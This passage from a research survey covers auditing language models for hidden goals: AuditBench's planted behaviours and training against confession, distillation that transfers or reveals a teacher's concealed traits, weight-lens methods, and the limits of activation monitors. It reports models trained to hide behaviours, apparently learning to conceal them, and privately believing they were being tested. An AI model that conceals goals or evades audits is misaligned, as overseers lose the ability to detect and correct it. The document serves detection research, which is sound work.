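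*AuditBench* turns this into a repeatable test with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing a model that has it, then trained each version in one of two ways not to confess. An AI agent tried to identify the behaviour, running 16 times on each model with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

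With only the ability to chat to the model, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied text openings for the target model to continue, and needed no access to the target's internals. Tools that read or alter activations did worse:

- On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.
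- On models trained on conversations, with the same weaker training, they made almost no difference.
- On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by more than three percentage points.

The agent often failed even when it had found the right evidence. For example, a sparse autoencoder showed competitive programming features in a model that cheated on impossible coding problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

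These audits are in some ways easier than checking a student. The audited behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which leaves clear traces in a model's activations, whereas a goal that arose during ordinary training might be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on implanted behaviours carries over to naturally occurring ones.

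### Distilling a teacher whose goal is known

Prasanna and colleagues distilled each of 14 *AuditBench* models into the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B. Each student learned from its teacher's 20 most likely tokens at each position in the teacher's replies to ordinary chat requests. The researchers then asked the students questions such as what makes them different from other AI assistants, under three instructions that encouraged honesty to different degrees, and counted how often the students admitted the teacher's hidden behaviour.

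| Instruction | Teachers | Students at their peak |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's fictional identity | 4% | 16% |
| Honesty | 7% | 40% |
| A direct question about its goals | 22% | 65% |

Students of a teacher with no planted behaviour almost never confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviours. They confessed up to 16.5% of the time to the other two, forming emotional bonds and self-promotion, which are both vague.

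One of the planted behaviours was to become peppier over a long conversation. The training data contained only single replies, which can't show this change, but the students confessed to the behaviour in over 80% of answers to the direct question. Removing every reply that openly showed the planted behaviour made no significant difference to confessions across the 14 students. In some students, confessions rose and then fell, which the researchers interpret as the students first learning the behaviour and later learning to hide it.

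This experiment uses the student as evidence about the teacher, because a student may be worse at keeping a secret. That reverses the inference from a benign teacher to its student, but the experiment is still relevant. The student began as the unmodified Llama, which differed from the teacher only by small add-on matrices. A whole-layer similarity score would therefore probably have been high both before distillation, when the student had none of the behaviours, and afterwards, when it had knowledge of them. When the student was the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't share the teacher's base model, it confessed in only 18% of answers to the direct question.

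Prasanna and colleagues measured only what the students admitted, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students would act on the behaviour or what had changed inside them. They examined the teachers' activations with a tool that translates them into text. When they started a teacher's answer with words about a secret goal, the planted behaviour appeared in the translations 32–41% of the time for the teachers above. It appeared only 5–6% of the time for teachers with the stronger training against confession, and their students' confession rate on the direct question reached only 7%. These results are consistent with a student learning about a goal more readily when the teacher represents it strongly, although the stronger training may simply have taught better concealment.

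A second experiment in the same paper suggests that distillation can transfer a teacher's skills without its goals. The teacher was a Qwen3 model told to love a certain animal, and the student was Llama 3.3 70B. One pass over 16,000 examples improved the student's mathematics and gave it a 34% preference for the animal. Sixteen passes over 1,000 of those examples improved its mathematics by about the same amount but gave it only a 2% preference. This helps a developer who distrusts the teacher but is a problem for one who trusts it, since a student could presumably learn a benign teacher's abilities without its good dispositions.

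*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that misalignment passes to the student even in on-policy distillation. The student's misbehaviour depended more on the kind of task the teacher had misbehaved on than on the subject matter. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) pairs a Qwen2.5-7B teacher told to be evil with a benign control, which is close to the design needed to measure a similarity test's pass rates.

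The direct experiment still seems to be missing. It would involve training many students of one benign teacher, secretly giving some of them a different goal while keeping their ordinary outputs close to the teacher's, and then running the similarity tests on all of them. The share of altered students that passed would replace the invented 80% in the calculation above.

### Reading a trait from what training changed

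A tester who has the student's starting weights may not need the teacher. The tester can instead examine $\Delta W$, the difference between the student's weights before and after distillation. This removes everything the student already had, which is most of what a similarity score measures.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* introduces one method, the weight lens. For each candidate word $w$, it takes the direction $\hat\tau_w$ that represents the word in the original model, then measures how strongly the weight change writes in that direction, summed over the matrices $m$ that write to the residual stream:

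$$s(w) = \sum_m \|\hat\tau_w^\top\, \Delta W_m\|^2$$

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions, with "owl" along the first and "cat" along the second, and the weight change was one matrix with rows (0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, 0). The score would be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 for "owl" and 0.01 for "cat". The lens would therefore rank "owl" first.

The researchers tested the lens on 30 students that had learned only from number sequences, each from a teacher with a favourite animal or colour. Among 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the student's trait first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For most of the other six, the top word was closely related to the trait, such as "kitten" for cat. Asking the students about their favourites was much less reliable. The lens ranks some word first even for a student with no trait, but its scores almost perfectly separated the 30 students from ten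 neutral ones.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find a subliminal trait without a list of candidate words. A teacher's trait affects all the data it writes, whereas task-specific skills vary from one dataset to another, so the part of the weight change that recurs across datasets should be the trait. The paper proves that this part can identify a subliminal trait without labels. In tests with animal preferences, amplifying this part showed what the trait was, and removing it had almost no effect on the student's performance.

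Both methods would suit a version of amplification in which each model starts from its predecessor's weights, and they would show what is new instead of how much is the same. But so far they have mostly found favourite animals and colours. A goal like "behave well until nobody is checking" can't be expressed in one word, as "owl" can, and might not correspond to any single direction. Egan and colleagues' method also looks for traits that the teacher's data carries consistently. If the teacher is benign and the student develops a different goal during one training run, that goal may not recur across datasets, and the method could treat it as noise.

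### How far researchers trust the tools

Researchers at the leading laboratories have become less ambitious about fully explaining how models work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering networks to problems whose solution would directly help with safety. Anthropic's team has also changed its priorities. Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

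Tools that translate activations into text have made the most progress. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Agents equipped with the method also beat other agents at auditing a deliberately misaligned model. Prasanna and colleagues applied this tool to their teachers, and it could also be applied to students.

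*Pando* (2026) reports that when a model's explanations of its behavior are faithful, prompting works at least as well as any method that uses the model's internals. When the model gives no explanation or a false one, as a student with a hidden goal would, some internal methods help, especially ones that trace an output back through the network's gradients.

Such methods are increasingly needed because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activations in production, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.
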